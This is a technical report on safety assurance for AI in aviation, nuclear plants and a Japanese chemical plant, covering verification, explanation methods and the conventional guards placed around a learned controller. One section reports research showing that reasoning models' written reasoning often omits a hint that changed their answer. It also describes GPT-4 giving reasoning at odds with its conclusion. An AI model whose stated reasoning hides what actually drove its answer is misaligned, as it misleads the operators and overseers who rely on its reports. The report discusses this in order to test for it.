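Simple limits on pixel values cannot separate these images from the rest. If the limits allow both a white figure and a black figure at the same spot in front of a grey wall, they also allow every shade in between, including the grey of the wall, so they admit a picture with nobody in it. If the system correctly found no pedestrian in that picture, a verifier would report it as a counterexample. Engineers could use many narrower sets of limits instead, but a complete list would have to include every image that contains a pedestrian and exclude all others, which is what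 a pedestrian detector does.

Local robustness avoids the problem by starting from an image that a person has already labelled. A proof shows that the system would still find the pedestrian in that image if every pixel changed slightly, but it does not cover pedestrians in other images. The permitted changes can also be physically tiny. In one competition problem based on indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof at that scale would help little with the distribution shift caused by a new lamp or a dirty lens.

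Some researchers replace the pixel limits with a second neural network that generates images. A few inputs control features of the image, such as the slant of a handwritten digit, and the verifier checks the classifier on every image the generator can produce within given limits. This permits larger and more realistic changes. But the proof covers only images the generator can produce, so it does not cover a person crouching behind a pipe if the generator never produces one.

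Formal verification is therefore most useful for models whose inputs have a physical meaning. The aerospace company Collins submitted networks that use sensor readings to predict how long an aircraft component will last, a task close to the pump-bearing example. One kind of property requires the prediction to stay within an expected range, and another requires it to move in the right direction when certain readings change. In 2026, seven tools solved all 62 of these problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. Such a proof could rule out predictions that a bearing recovers as its vibration gets worse, but it would not catch every plausible error.

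### What aviation regulators expect

Conventional aviation software standards require developers to trace requirements to lines of code. Developers cannot do this for a trained network, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an approach called learning assurance. According to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*, the approach came out of a joint study with a Swiss start-up. Under learning assurance, developers have to justify how they collected and labelled the data, how they trained the model, and how they know it will perform well on new inputs.

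The evidence for the ACAS Xu networks might include a comparison with the original table, simulated encounters, proofs of selected properties, and a check that the version on the aircraft behaves like the one engineers verified. The simulations would cover some of what the proofs leave out.

EASA (2026) also expects developers to declare an operating domain. For ACAS Xu, much of this domain could be numerical limits. The widest of the ten properties covers distances up to 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) and drone speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second. A simple program could detect that a drone flying at 50 feet per second is outside those limits and switch to another method.

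EASA distinguishes four levels of AI by the role of the human user. Level 0 AI processes information without being linked to a decision. Level 1 AI assists a person, level 2 AI makes decisions or acts under human oversight, and level 3 AI works with little or no human intervention in real time. The same ACAS Xu networks could probably fall under level 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether a remote pilot decides on each turn, supervises a drone that turns by itself, or does not monitor it.

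EASA wants the level of explanation to fit the safety and operational context. A remote pilot with a few seconds to react might need only the other aircraft's position and the advised turn. An accident investigator would want the recorded inputs, all five scores and the network version. EASA also expects authorities to understand a system's purpose, limits and assumptions.

EASA asks for more evidence where people rely more heavily on an AI system. An AI-based tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. The same reasoning could apply to neural network verifiers. If a safety case relies on a verifier's answer, the assessor needs evidence that the verifier is correct, but needs much less if a separate program has checked its proof.

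These expectations are not yet settled rules. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal contains detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act. Bailey reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that it covers AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the consultation was to last three months, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of its guidance, the AI Concept Paper. In September 2026, it still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal, and its list of recent work did not include the second proposal.

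The industry standard has also taken longer than planned. A joint committee of SAE International, an American engineering body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on the standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. EUROCAE released a draft for consultation in August 2025, when the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that June, still listed it as under development. EUROCAE also planned a separate report, targeted for June 2027, on the gaps that remain for reinforcement learning.

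American applicants face similar uncertainty. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report published in June, describes great potential for AI in uses such as collision avoidance, but also uncertainty about how to certify these uses with confidence. The research ended in September 2024, so it predates the latest verification tools. The joint standard will have an American edition, so it could eventually give applicants on both sides of the Atlantic a common starting point. Until then, a developer would do best to agree early with the regulator on which properties to prove and what other evidence to provide.

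Rail manufacturers have so far been more cautious, according to employees of one of them, Alstom. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) write that the industry currently uses AI only for functions that are not safety-critical. The strictest rail functions, such as the interlocking that keeps trains off conflicting routes, must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. By comparison, a model that makes one decision per second and gets 99% of them right makes 36 errors an hour, although many of these might be harmless. They suggest calculating a robustness guarantee for each prediction during operation, and switching to a slower method or a person when the guarantee is too weak. This could catch answers that a small disturbance might change, but not cases where the model misses an obstacle on the track and would still miss it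 if the pixels changed slightly.

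## Detecting anomalies in a reactor: what an explanation can prove

The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs each, and engineers can specify at least some of how they should behave. An anomaly detector for a reactor may read hundreds of sensors, and nobody can list every fault it should detect. But if it could explain its alarms, a person could check them one at a time. In 2025, regulators, licensees and suppliers from seven countries considered how much such explanations would add to a safety case.

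### The RegLab exercise

They met through the International RegLab Project, a series of four regulatory sandboxes coordinated by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. According to the agency's *International RegLab Project*, the series runs until August 2027, and a regulator's participation does not imply that it endorses a technology. *International Regulatory Sandbox* (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025) traces the idea to ONR's 2023 pilot. An international trial followed in November 2024, on AI that plans maintenance by itself and AI that writes safety documents.

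The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *AI in nuclear operations* describes the first full cycle, which included a two-day workshop in Toronto in October 2025 with about 30 participants. The participants invented a system that monitors live data from many sensors for behaviour outside the expected norms, and gave it four aims. The right-hand column below is this report's addition and shows how much the aims differ in what depends on the AI.

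| Aim | If the AI misses a fault |
|---|---|
| Detect plant faults early | Staff lose a warning, but the existing alarms still work |
| Understand how risk at the plant changes | Staff may think the plant is safer than it is |
| Schedule maintenance by risk | A worn part may stay in service too long |
| Justify operating closer to the plant's limits | The plant has less margin left when the fault becomes obvious |

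Participants also wrote a mock case for the system, covering safety, security, environmental protection and safeguards (measures against the diversion of nuclear material). According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, they concluded that explainable AI is essential for supporting a safety justification but insufficient by itself where the safety implications are high. They wanted AI systems to "show their working" in a form that people can quantify and audit.

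Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) gives some of the reasoning in the full report. Participants wanted independent checks on the data and tight limits on where an AI system may operate, because the system is only as reliable as its training data. An explanation cannot replace those checks. If somebody labelled leaking valves as healthy throughout the training data, an explanation can accurately show why the model classifies the next leaking valve as healthy.

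Participants insisted on diverse and redundant barriers for operation closer to the plant's limits. They suggested hybrid modelling, in which fixed rules or a physics model must confirm the AI's output, or in which the AI only supplements a conventional analysis.

Missed faults are another reason for caution, because an operator reads an explanation after an alarm, and a missed fault raises no alarm. The software could explain every "normal" result as well, but at one result per second that makes 86,400 explanations a day. Explanations can therefore help people reject false positives, but they do little about false negatives. They help least with the fourth aim, which depends on treating the absence of an alarm as evidence that the plant is healthy.

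### Who will use the explanation

A model's designer has days to study an explanation and can act on it by retraining the model. Suppose every pump fault in the training data occurred in summer. If an explanation shows that the model relies mainly on the temperature of the river water, the designer can add winter faults to the data. An unreliable explanation method does limited harm in this case, because the designer will test the retrained model anyway.

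An assessor has to judge outputs the model has not yet produced. Even many sensible explanations show only that the model can be right for good reasons, not what it will do with the next fault. Explanations are more useful when they are used to test a specific claim, such as that the model can detect a failed thermometer without relying on that thermometer.

Operators may have only minutes to act in an emergency. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) suggests giving them less detail then, so that they don't spend that time reading. Sometimes it may be best to give them no detail at all. In a report on automation, Idaho National Laboratory and the Norwegian institute IFE consider letting fail-safe automation run invisibly in the background so that operators can attend to something else. They still want licensees and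 regulators to be able to trace what happened when automation fails.

### Models that people can read

The most direct way to get a faithful explanation is to use a model simple enough to read. For example, a small decision tree might raise an alarm when the outlet temperature is above 320°C and the flow is below 80% of normal. The rule that produced the alarm is then its explanation. However, a tree with 10,000 branches is hardly easier to review than a neural network.

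Luckcuck and colleagues propose a readable decision-maker for a rover that patrols a radioactive waste store. It stores explicit beliefs, such as "there is an obstacle ahead", and chooses among plans that people wrote in advance. An operator could ask why the rover went to waypoint C instead of B, and an inspector could ask why it cannot go to waypoint X. To answer the inspector, the software would try out the instruction internally and report which safety rule prevented it. This second kind of question is unusually useful to an assessor because it tests behaviour before the rover moves. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the system.

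Neural networks would still handle narrower tasks in this design, such as classifying what the camera sees. If the network mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the rover's explanation will be that an obstacle blocked its path. That explanation accurately describes the rover's decision but is wrong about what is in the store. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest showing the operator a picture of the supposed obstacle, which helps because a person can recognise a shadow. A reactor operator has no equivalent picture to check when the anomaly is a strange combination of pressures.

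### Dividing an alarm between two sensors

Feature attribution methods estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output, without changing the model. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) uses two popular ones in its research on AI for nuclear plants. Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) makes many small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula that holds near that input. Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) uses Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members.

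Suppose a model computes an anomaly score from two sensors, A and B. The score is 0 with neither sensor's reading, 0.2 with A alone, 0.5 with B alone, and 0.9 with both. A sensor's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the sensors could be added.

| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |
| B first, then A | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.5 |
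| **Average** | **0.3** | **0.6** |

The two values add up to the full score of 0.9. Separately, the sensors account for 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. The remaining 0.2 appears only when both readings are present, and the method splits it equally between the two sensors.

For n sensors, the value for sensor i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here the sum covers every set S of sensors that excludes i, |S| is the number of sensors in S, and v(S) is the model's output with only those sensors. A learned anomaly detector at Argonne National Laboratory has 31 sensors, which makes more than two billion sets to evaluate. Software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample of sets.

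Without sensor A, the score would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, a larger drop than the 0.3 attributed to A. An operator who learned that A was broken and subtracted 0.3 would wrongly expect a score of 0.6. If the alarm sounds at 0.55 or above, the operator would expect it to continue when it would in fact stop.

A model also usually cannot run with a sensor missing, so the software has to substitute another reading, such as the sensor's average. Different substitutes can give different attributions. A substitute can also create impossible conditions, such as a hot reading right beside a cold one in the same pipe, and the attribution then depends partly on how the model responds to them.

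More importantly, every number in the calculation came from the model, so B gets 0.6 whether the coolant is overheating or B has drifted out of calibration. If two thermometers always agreed in the training data, one model might use only the first and another only the second. Their scores would be identical throughout the training data, but their attributions would be opposite. A designer could learn from the attributions which broken thermometer would disable each model, but an operator could not learn what is heating the pipe.

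### Altering the model to test the explanation

If an explanation reflects what the model computed, changing the computation should change the explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) applied this idea to methods that highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier. It replaced the parameters of trained networks with random values, layer by layer, starting from the output, which destroyed what the networks had learned.

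Some methods passed, including simple gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel. But guided backpropagation still produced almost the same pictures after the researchers scrambled the upper layers. Its pictures looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects, which a program can do without identifying them. Asking people whether the pictures looked reasonable could not have revealed this problem.

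A licensee could run the same test on an anomaly detector in an afternoon. Passing it is only a minimum, because an explanation can change when the model changes and still be wrong. Other common measures are even weaker evidence of faithfulness. One of Idaho National Laboratory's measures is the number of features in an explanation, but a short explanation can still list the wrong sensors.

Researchers can also study a network's internal parts directly, which is called mechanistic interpretability. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, Lee (2025) trained a small language model further on 80% of 1,304 questions and answers about boiling water reactors, and kept the rest for evaluation. He then picked, from one late layer, six of the neurons whose average activity had changed most.

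To see whether these neurons mattered, Lee set their outputs to zero and asked the evaluation questions again. He scored the answers with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference answer.

| Version of the model | Average BLEU score |
|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 0.027 |
| After the extra training | 0.150 |
| After the extra training, six neurons silenced | 0.139 |

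The drop from 0.150 to 0.139 was statistically significant, so the six neurons do contribute something. Lee considers the work a path towards "nuclear-grade" assurance, but that path looks long. The extra training raised the score by 0.123, and silencing the neurons removed only 0.011 of that, or about 9%, so the rest of the improvement must come from elsewhere in the network. An assessor would also want to know what happens when six randomly chosen neurons are silenced. BLEU does not measure whether an answer is true, as Lee acknowledges, so a model could score well while giving the wrong valve number.

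One advantage of silencing over attribution is that it intervenes in the computation itself. Engineers could use it to answer narrow questions, such as whether a particular group of neurons is needed to detect a particular fault, but it cannot yet fully explain why a model raised an alarm.

### Diagnosis from physics

Engineers can build their knowledge of pumps and heat exchangers into a diagnostic program, as Argonne did with PRO-AID. The software dates back to the 1990s, according to *Staying Ahead of the Curve* (Menser, 2024). It compares sensor readings with equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, and looks for equations that no longer balance.

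Consider a heat exchanger in which a hot stream of liquid sodium warms a cold one. If the flows are equal and no heat escapes, the hot stream must cool by as much as the cold stream warms:

(hot in − hot out) − (cold out − cold in) = 0

Suppose the hot stream cools from 300°C to 240°C while the cold stream warms from 180°C to 240°C. Both changes are 60°C, so the equation balances. If the thermometer at the hot outlet starts reading 250°C, the hot stream appears to cool by only 50°C, and the left-hand side becomes −10. Engineers call this difference a residual, and an operator can check it by hand.

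One residual cannot identify the faulty thermometer, because an error in any of the four could have caused it. PRO-AID therefore uses several overlapping equations and checks which ones fail together. Some equations replace a real sensor with a "virtual" one, a value calculated from other measurements.

*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes a test on a working sodium loop at Argonne. The loop's operators added 10°C to the reading of thermometer TC 117, at the hot outlet of a heat exchanger. About a minute later, five residuals had moved away from zero, in a pattern that matched only one fault on PRO-AID's list, a fault in TC 117.

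All five failed equations use TC 117, but they also share two flow values, so an error in one of those might also explain the failures. A sixth residual stayed at zero. Judging by the numbering, its equation uses the same flows but replaces TC 117 with a virtual sensor. If so, a wrong flow value would have made this residual nonzero too, so TC 117 is the likely fault. An attribution score doesn't provide reasoning like this, where each step is a statement about the plant that somebody can check with a different instrument.

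The program takes a minute because it has to distinguish a fault from random noise. A program that averages its readings needs about four times as many to detect an error half the size with the same certainty. The test used one large, sudden error, so it does not show how PRO-AID would handle a thermometer that drifts by 2°C over a year. By 2025 the software had also processed data from the loop in real time, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Advanced Controls* (2025).

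The learned detector with 31 sensors monitors the same loop. The National Association of Manufacturers' *Machine Learning Could Solve Nuclear Reactor Problem* says that it found irregularities quickly and correctly, but that random spikes could cause false alarms because it sends an alert whenever one passes a fixed threshold. PRO-AID should be less prone to this because a diagnosis has to fit several equations at once. Argonne National Laboratory says the method minimises false alarms and reports successful tests on light-water reactors, but it gives no rate of false alarms or missed faults, so the two can't be compared fairly.

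A physics model can also be wrong about the plant. If both thermometers on the hot stream read 10°C too high, the heat balance above still comes to zero, and another equation is needed to detect the error. PRO-AID builds its model from the plant's piping diagram, using generative AI to convert the drawing into code, so an engineer has to check that the software has not missed a branch. It also recalibrates its parameters during operation. That may reduce false alarms as equipment ages, but an assessor should ask whether it could also hide slow wear, which is one of the problems the system is meant to detect.

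### Whether written reasoning is evidence

Dave and colleagues connected PRO-AID to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, so that operators could ask questions in ordinary English. PRO-AID, the physics program, made the diagnosis, and GPT-4 put it into words. When asked about TC 117, GPT-4 described a sudden rise in the average reading and in the scatter, and correctly suggested a fault.

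For TC 119, a healthy thermometer, the model described a steadily rising average and said that growing scatter made the readings "less consistent over time", yet it concluded that the sensor was operating normally. Dave and colleagues count this as a correct answer, and the conclusion is correct. But the evidence the model gave suggests a fault, so an operator who followed its reasoning would have been more likely to suspect the sensor. The model may have taken its conclusion from PRO-AID's diagnosis and then described the statistics separately, but nobody can tell from the text.

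Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. They generate this reasoning word by word, like any other text, so it may not be a complete record of the computation. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in their 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it.

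Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are long out of date, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful because it needs no access to a model's internals.

A licensee could adapt this test for a diagnostic assistant. Testers would give the assistant 100 recorded faults, then repeat them with a maintenance note that names the wrong sensor as the cause. If the note changes the diagnosis in 20 cases and the written reasoning mentions the note in only five of them, an operator reading the other 15 would not know that it had changed the diagnosis. A good result would be reassuring only about the kinds of influence tested.

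Written reasoning can still be useful as a list of things to check. If an assistant writes that flow has fallen by 10%, the operator can look at the flow meter. The meter reading is evidence about the plant regardless of how the model produced the claim. With PRO-AID, displaying the failed equations directly would give operators the same information without the risk of the language model garbling it.

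### Whether explanations help operators decide

Explanations helped workers a great deal in a factory experiment reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. The workers looked for missing, wrong or faulty components in electronic products with help from an AI system. Some saw only the AI's assessment, while others also saw a heatmap of the areas it was based on.

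| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the scores on defective and sound products, so these figures imply that workers wrongly rejected about 4.8% of sound products without explanations and 0.4% with them. Workers did better on both kinds of product, so they had not simply become more inclined to call products defective. The estimated gain in balanced accuracy was 7.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 12.0.

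These workers had the product in front of them and could check the spot marked on the heatmap for a missing component. A control-room operator who learns that sensor B contributed 0.6 to an alarm cannot look inside the reactor, so the explanation may help much less. Operators would probably benefit more from an explanation that directs them to an independent instrument.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, covers 20 papers on explainability. In several, explanations increased trust and reliance, particularly in complex visual tasks, but more trust is an improvement only if the AI is trustworthy. In others, explanations increased mental workload, slowed people down or failed to improve trust.

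Two studies used settings closer to a reactor control room. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, people diagnosed spacecraft faults with an AI's help. They did significantly worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, which was also when the more advanced explanations were particularly helpful. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* compared students with experienced controllers and found the students more willing to use AI. Engineering students are easier to recruit than licensed operators, but this result is a reason not to test a reactor system on them, because they may be more easily persuaded.

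There is little evidence from reactor operators themselves. Vilim (2016), in *Operator Support Technologies for Fault Tolerance and Resilence*, describes a scenario in which a sensor fault disturbed the line that draws off some of the reactor's cooling water. PRO-AID alerted the operator three seconds after the fault began and identified the failed temperature sensor. The operator then took manual control of a valve, so the line did not have to be isolated. *Computerized operator support system and human performance in the control room* reports on a trial of a support system with two licensed crews in a full-scale simulator. A trial of that size can show that a display is confusing, but it is too small to measure an error rate. In July 2026, Cho and Lee noted in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* that there was still little discussion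 of how to present AI diagnoses to operators.

A larger trial would have to separate good advice from bad. In a hypothetical simulator test with 100 faults, the AI is right about 90 and wrong about ten, and operators reject its advice only when it is wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 81 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
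| Right decisions in total | 87 | 91 |

Explanations raised the total from 87 to 91, but operators now catch only three of the AI's ten mistakes, down from six. The higher total therefore doesn't prove that the explanations work. This would be a case of automation bias made worse by a persuasive explanation. If the safety case counts on operators to stop wrong advice, the number of mistakes they catch (second row) is the figure that matters, and the licensee should leave the explanations out here.

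### Should high-stakes uses exclude opaque models?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gave the best-known argument for excluding opaque models in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argued that a separate explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model would be the model. If the explanation is wrong in one case in ten, people cannot trust it in any particular case. She also disputed that opaque models are more accurate. When the data consist of meaningful measurements, a carefully built interpretable model often does about as well.

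Plant data consist largely of such measurements, so the argument fits anomaly detection better than it fits weld radiographs. The UK Atomic Energy Authority, which does research on fusion and robotics, takes a similar position on safety functions but does not rule out opaque models everywhere. UKAEA (2024) classifies AI by how far engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards, and by how directly the plant relies on it. It advises against combining an advanced class of technology with an advanced level of use. Following this advice, engineers might use a neural network to help design a protection system or diagnose its faults, but should not use one as the protection system itself.

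The opposing view is that approval depends on what happens when the model is wrong, and that people can limit the consequences without understanding why it erred. *ONR's Artificial intelligence*, which reports the views of an expert panel, recommends defence in depth with an independent system that does not use AI. Engineers already accept some equipment on this basis, such as pressure relief valves, which people can rely on without knowing why the controller let the pressure rise.

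For the first of RegLab's four aims, the second view is stronger. If the existing alarms stay in place and operators respond to them as before, an opaque detector that gives earlier warnings can only add information, except that its false alarms may distract operators. Excluding it could make the plant less safe. Suppose a readable model gives early warning of 80 faults in 100 and an opaque one does so for 95. By choosing the readable model, the licensee would give up 15 early warnings in exchange for explanations that operators might not have time to read. But if the two models perform about equally well, the licensee has little reason to choose the opaque one, and Rudin's argument is a reason for licensees to at least build a readable model and compare the two.

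Maintenance is less clear-cut, because a licensee that postpones a pump inspection based on a detector's output loses a check that might have revealed the detector's mistake. The licensee could keep a maximum interval between inspections, whatever the AI recommends, and lengthen it only as inspections confirm the predictions.

Operating closer to the limits is the hardest aim to support under either view. A faithful explanation of the AI's alarms would not reveal the faults it had missed. Independent protection may not be enough either, because the plant would be giving up some of the margin that allows the protection time to act. The licensee would have to show that the conventional shutdown system still works in time from the new operating point when the AI has detected nothing. If conventional analysis can show that, the analysis justifies the change, rather than the AI.

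## A chemical plant run by a learned controller: guards around the model

At a synthetic rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a trained model has adjusted two valves by itself for more than four years, whereas an anomaly detector leaves the decision to a person. The companies involved surrounded the model with conventional protection rather than trying to prove that it would always choose well, so the safety argument depends largely on how good that protection is.

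### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The plant makes butadiene, a flammable gas used to make synthetic rubber. A distillation column separates it from hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. The liquid in the column has to stay near a set level to protect product quality, and the owner wants to heat the column with as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Sudden rain or snow upsets this balance. Conventional controllers could not correct for this, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, Control Global's account of a 2026 talk by the plant's owner. Yokogawa, an industrial control systems maker that sponsored the account, developed the learned controller with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

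The controller uses reinforcement learning, so its behaviour depends on the reward function. A function that rewarded only low steam use would not train the model to keep the level steady. Yokogawa (2022) and Control Global describe four stages of training and testing, and the evidence from each stage has a different gap.

| Stage | What happened | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The model learned by trial and error on a simulated plant | Whether the real plant behaves the same way |
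| Past data | Engineers checked the model's choices against operating records, including past problems | What the plant would have done after a different choice |
| Live advice, for six months | Operators reviewed the model's settings and entered those they accepted | What the rejected settings would have done |
| Direct control, for 35 days | The model moved the valves itself | How it handles rare disturbances |

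At one adjustment every 15 minutes, six months of advice amounts to about 17,500 proposals. The companies have not published how many of these the operators rejected or why, which would be some of the best evidence about the model.

During the 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, nobody had to take over and every product met its specification. Yokogawa (2023) then reported almost a year of stable control, with outside temperatures varying by about 40°C. The controller used 40% less steam than manual control to maintain the level. The owner, by then called ENEOS Materials, adopted it for regular use. By 2026, the company was reporting more than four years of operation without problems caused by the model.

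These are the companies' own results, and none of their accounts mentions a regulator approving the controller. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after the plant was changed during a maintenance shutdown. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that a new, more stable version started work in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day test. Both could be true if the old model still worked and engineers chose to replace it, but the 35 days and the following year would then be evidence about different models, which matters for a safety case.

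Operators can stop the AI and return to normal operation. During the 35 days, however, several phoned a manager to ask whether they were allowed to, because the model was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. A phone call could use up most of the time available in an emergency, so operators need permission in advance. Conventional controllers never managed these two valves, so "normal operation" presumably means adjusting them by hand. That skill will fade if the AI does the job for years, so operators also need practice.

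The other protections do not depend on anyone's judgement. Fixed rules limit the AI's outputs, and the plant kept its existing alarms and its interlocks, which block an action unless set conditions hold. The control system also works with emergency shutdown and fire protection equipment. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

### Japan's guidelines

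The Yokogawa manager who proposed the trial already knew the plant's head of production engineering from a committee that wrote national guidelines on AI in refineries and chemical plants. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, which combines two ministries and the fire agency, is responsible for the guidelines. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency (2021) circulated the second edition, *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), to local authorities as advice.

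The guidelines distinguish three levels of quality. One of the seven worked examples in the council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) is a distillation controller from Yokogawa and JSR, which then owned the Yokkaichi plant. The example appears to cover the same project at its advisory stage.

| Level | What it covers | In the distillation example |
|---|---|---|
| Quality in use | What the whole system must achieve | Keep equipment within its permitted limits; use less energy than before |
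| External quality | What the model must deliver to achieve this | Outputs within a matching range; energy efficiency above a set value |
| Internal quality | How developers build, test and maintain the model | Training data from a simulator; test data from a year of real operation |

A few lines of conventional code could guarantee that the model's outputs stay within a range, however bad the model is, but saving energy requires a good model.

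The council sets the required level of "risk avoidance" by the harm a wrong output could do and by what people do with that output. In this simplified version of its table, a higher number means stricter requirements.

| Worst result of a wrong output | AI acts directly | A person confirms each decision | AI only supplies information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of at least ¥100 million | Full assessment | Full assessment | Full assessment |
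| Injury needing medical care, or at least ¥10 million | Full assessment | Full assessment | 0.2 |
| Scratches, or less than ¥10 million | Full assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Full assessment" means applying the functional safety standards for electronic protection systems. These standards define four safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL 1 function fails, on average, 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and each higher level is ten times stricter. The council forbids giving a model any function at SIL 2 or above.

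In the worked example, an operator decides whether to use each setting. If a wrong setting could do minor damage, the requirement would be 0.2, but letting the same model move the valves itself would require a full assessment. The worked example therefore does not cover how the plant has used its controller since 2022. An example from ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks is closer to that use because the system acts directly. Its developers also require it to report when plant conditions move outside those in its training.

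An owner can lower the required level by adding protection. A mechanism that runs constantly to correct the model's outputs, built to functional safety standards, lowers it by one step, for example from 0.2 to 0.1. If independent safety systems ensure that a wrong output cannot injure anyone or cause direct damage, the level falls to 0 and only ordinary quality control is still required.

Developers either meet each requirement that applies or explain why it is irrelevant, and the council provides a template for recording this. NITE (2022), a Japanese public body that evaluates technology, proposed that applicants complete the template as a self-check when their AI had not yet been tried in the field. A completed template makes gaps easier to find, but an assessor still has to see the test results behind it. The guidelines leave out hardware failures, other software and cybersecurity, so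 even a perfect record covers only part of a safety case.

Japanese engineers have begun adapting this scheme to nuclear plants. *Developing a Basic Approach to AI Quality in the Nuclear Field*, by Kawai, Onodera and colleagues, presents a draft that changes how the risk level is set. Adelard lists ISO/IEC 5469, an international document published in 2024, among the main documents on AI and functional safety. As a technical report, it describes methods without setting requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design one, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, as at Yokkaichi. A successor project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, aims to add requirements.

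### What a guard has to do

In the general design, the AI proposes an action, a guard checks it against limits and changes or blocks it if necessary, and an independent shutdown system acts if the plant itself passes a limit. The shutdown system should work whatever the AI and the guard do.

Both need to measure the right variables. A guard that checks only valve positions would accept a setting that is safe on a normal day but overfills the column when the feed suddenly increases, so it must also measure the liquid level. If the guard reads the same level sensor as the AI and that sensor sticks at 50%, neither will detect that the column is filling up.

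They also have to act in time. In an invented column, the AI keeps the level between 45% and 55%, and liquid damages the equipment at 90%. With the valves in the worst position, the level rises by 2 percentage points a minute. The shutdown system takes one minute to act, liquid already in the pipes then adds 3 points, and its sensor may read 2 points too low. It therefore has to trip at a reading of:

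90 − (2 × 1) − 3 − 2 = 83%

The guard should take over early enough to avoid a shutdown. It checks the level every ten seconds, and the conventional controller it switches to needs four minutes to stop the rise, so the level could climb by 8.3 points before it stops rising. The guard needs another 4 points of margin because its sensor might read 2 points low and the shutdown sensor 2 points high. The table compares this guard with an operator who takes ten minutes to respond to an alarm and then needs the same four minutes to stop the rise.

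| Protection | Fastest rise per minute | Highest possible reading on the shutdown sensor | Does it avoid a shutdown at 83%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard takes over at 70% | 2 points | 82.3% | Yes |
| Operator responds to an alarm at 60% | 2 points | 92% | No |
| The same operator, with a guard that limits valve movements | 1 point | 78% | Yes |

In the last row, the guard halves how fast the AI's worst choices can raise the level, which gives the operator enough time. But the same limit slows the AI's response to a sudden downpour, so the engineers would need to check that it can still handle one.

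The table also shows how to choose the takeover point. At 56%, small fluctuations would keep switching the AI off, and the plant would lose most of the benefit. At 75%, the shutdown system could trip before the guard had stopped the rise. A takeover point from about 60% to 70% might work. But if the level could rise by 5 points a minute, the shutdown system would have to trip at 80% and the guard would have to take over at about 55%, the top of the AI's normal range. That would leave no room for this kind of guard, so engineers would have to fit a bigger vessel, speed up the fallback or restrict the valves.

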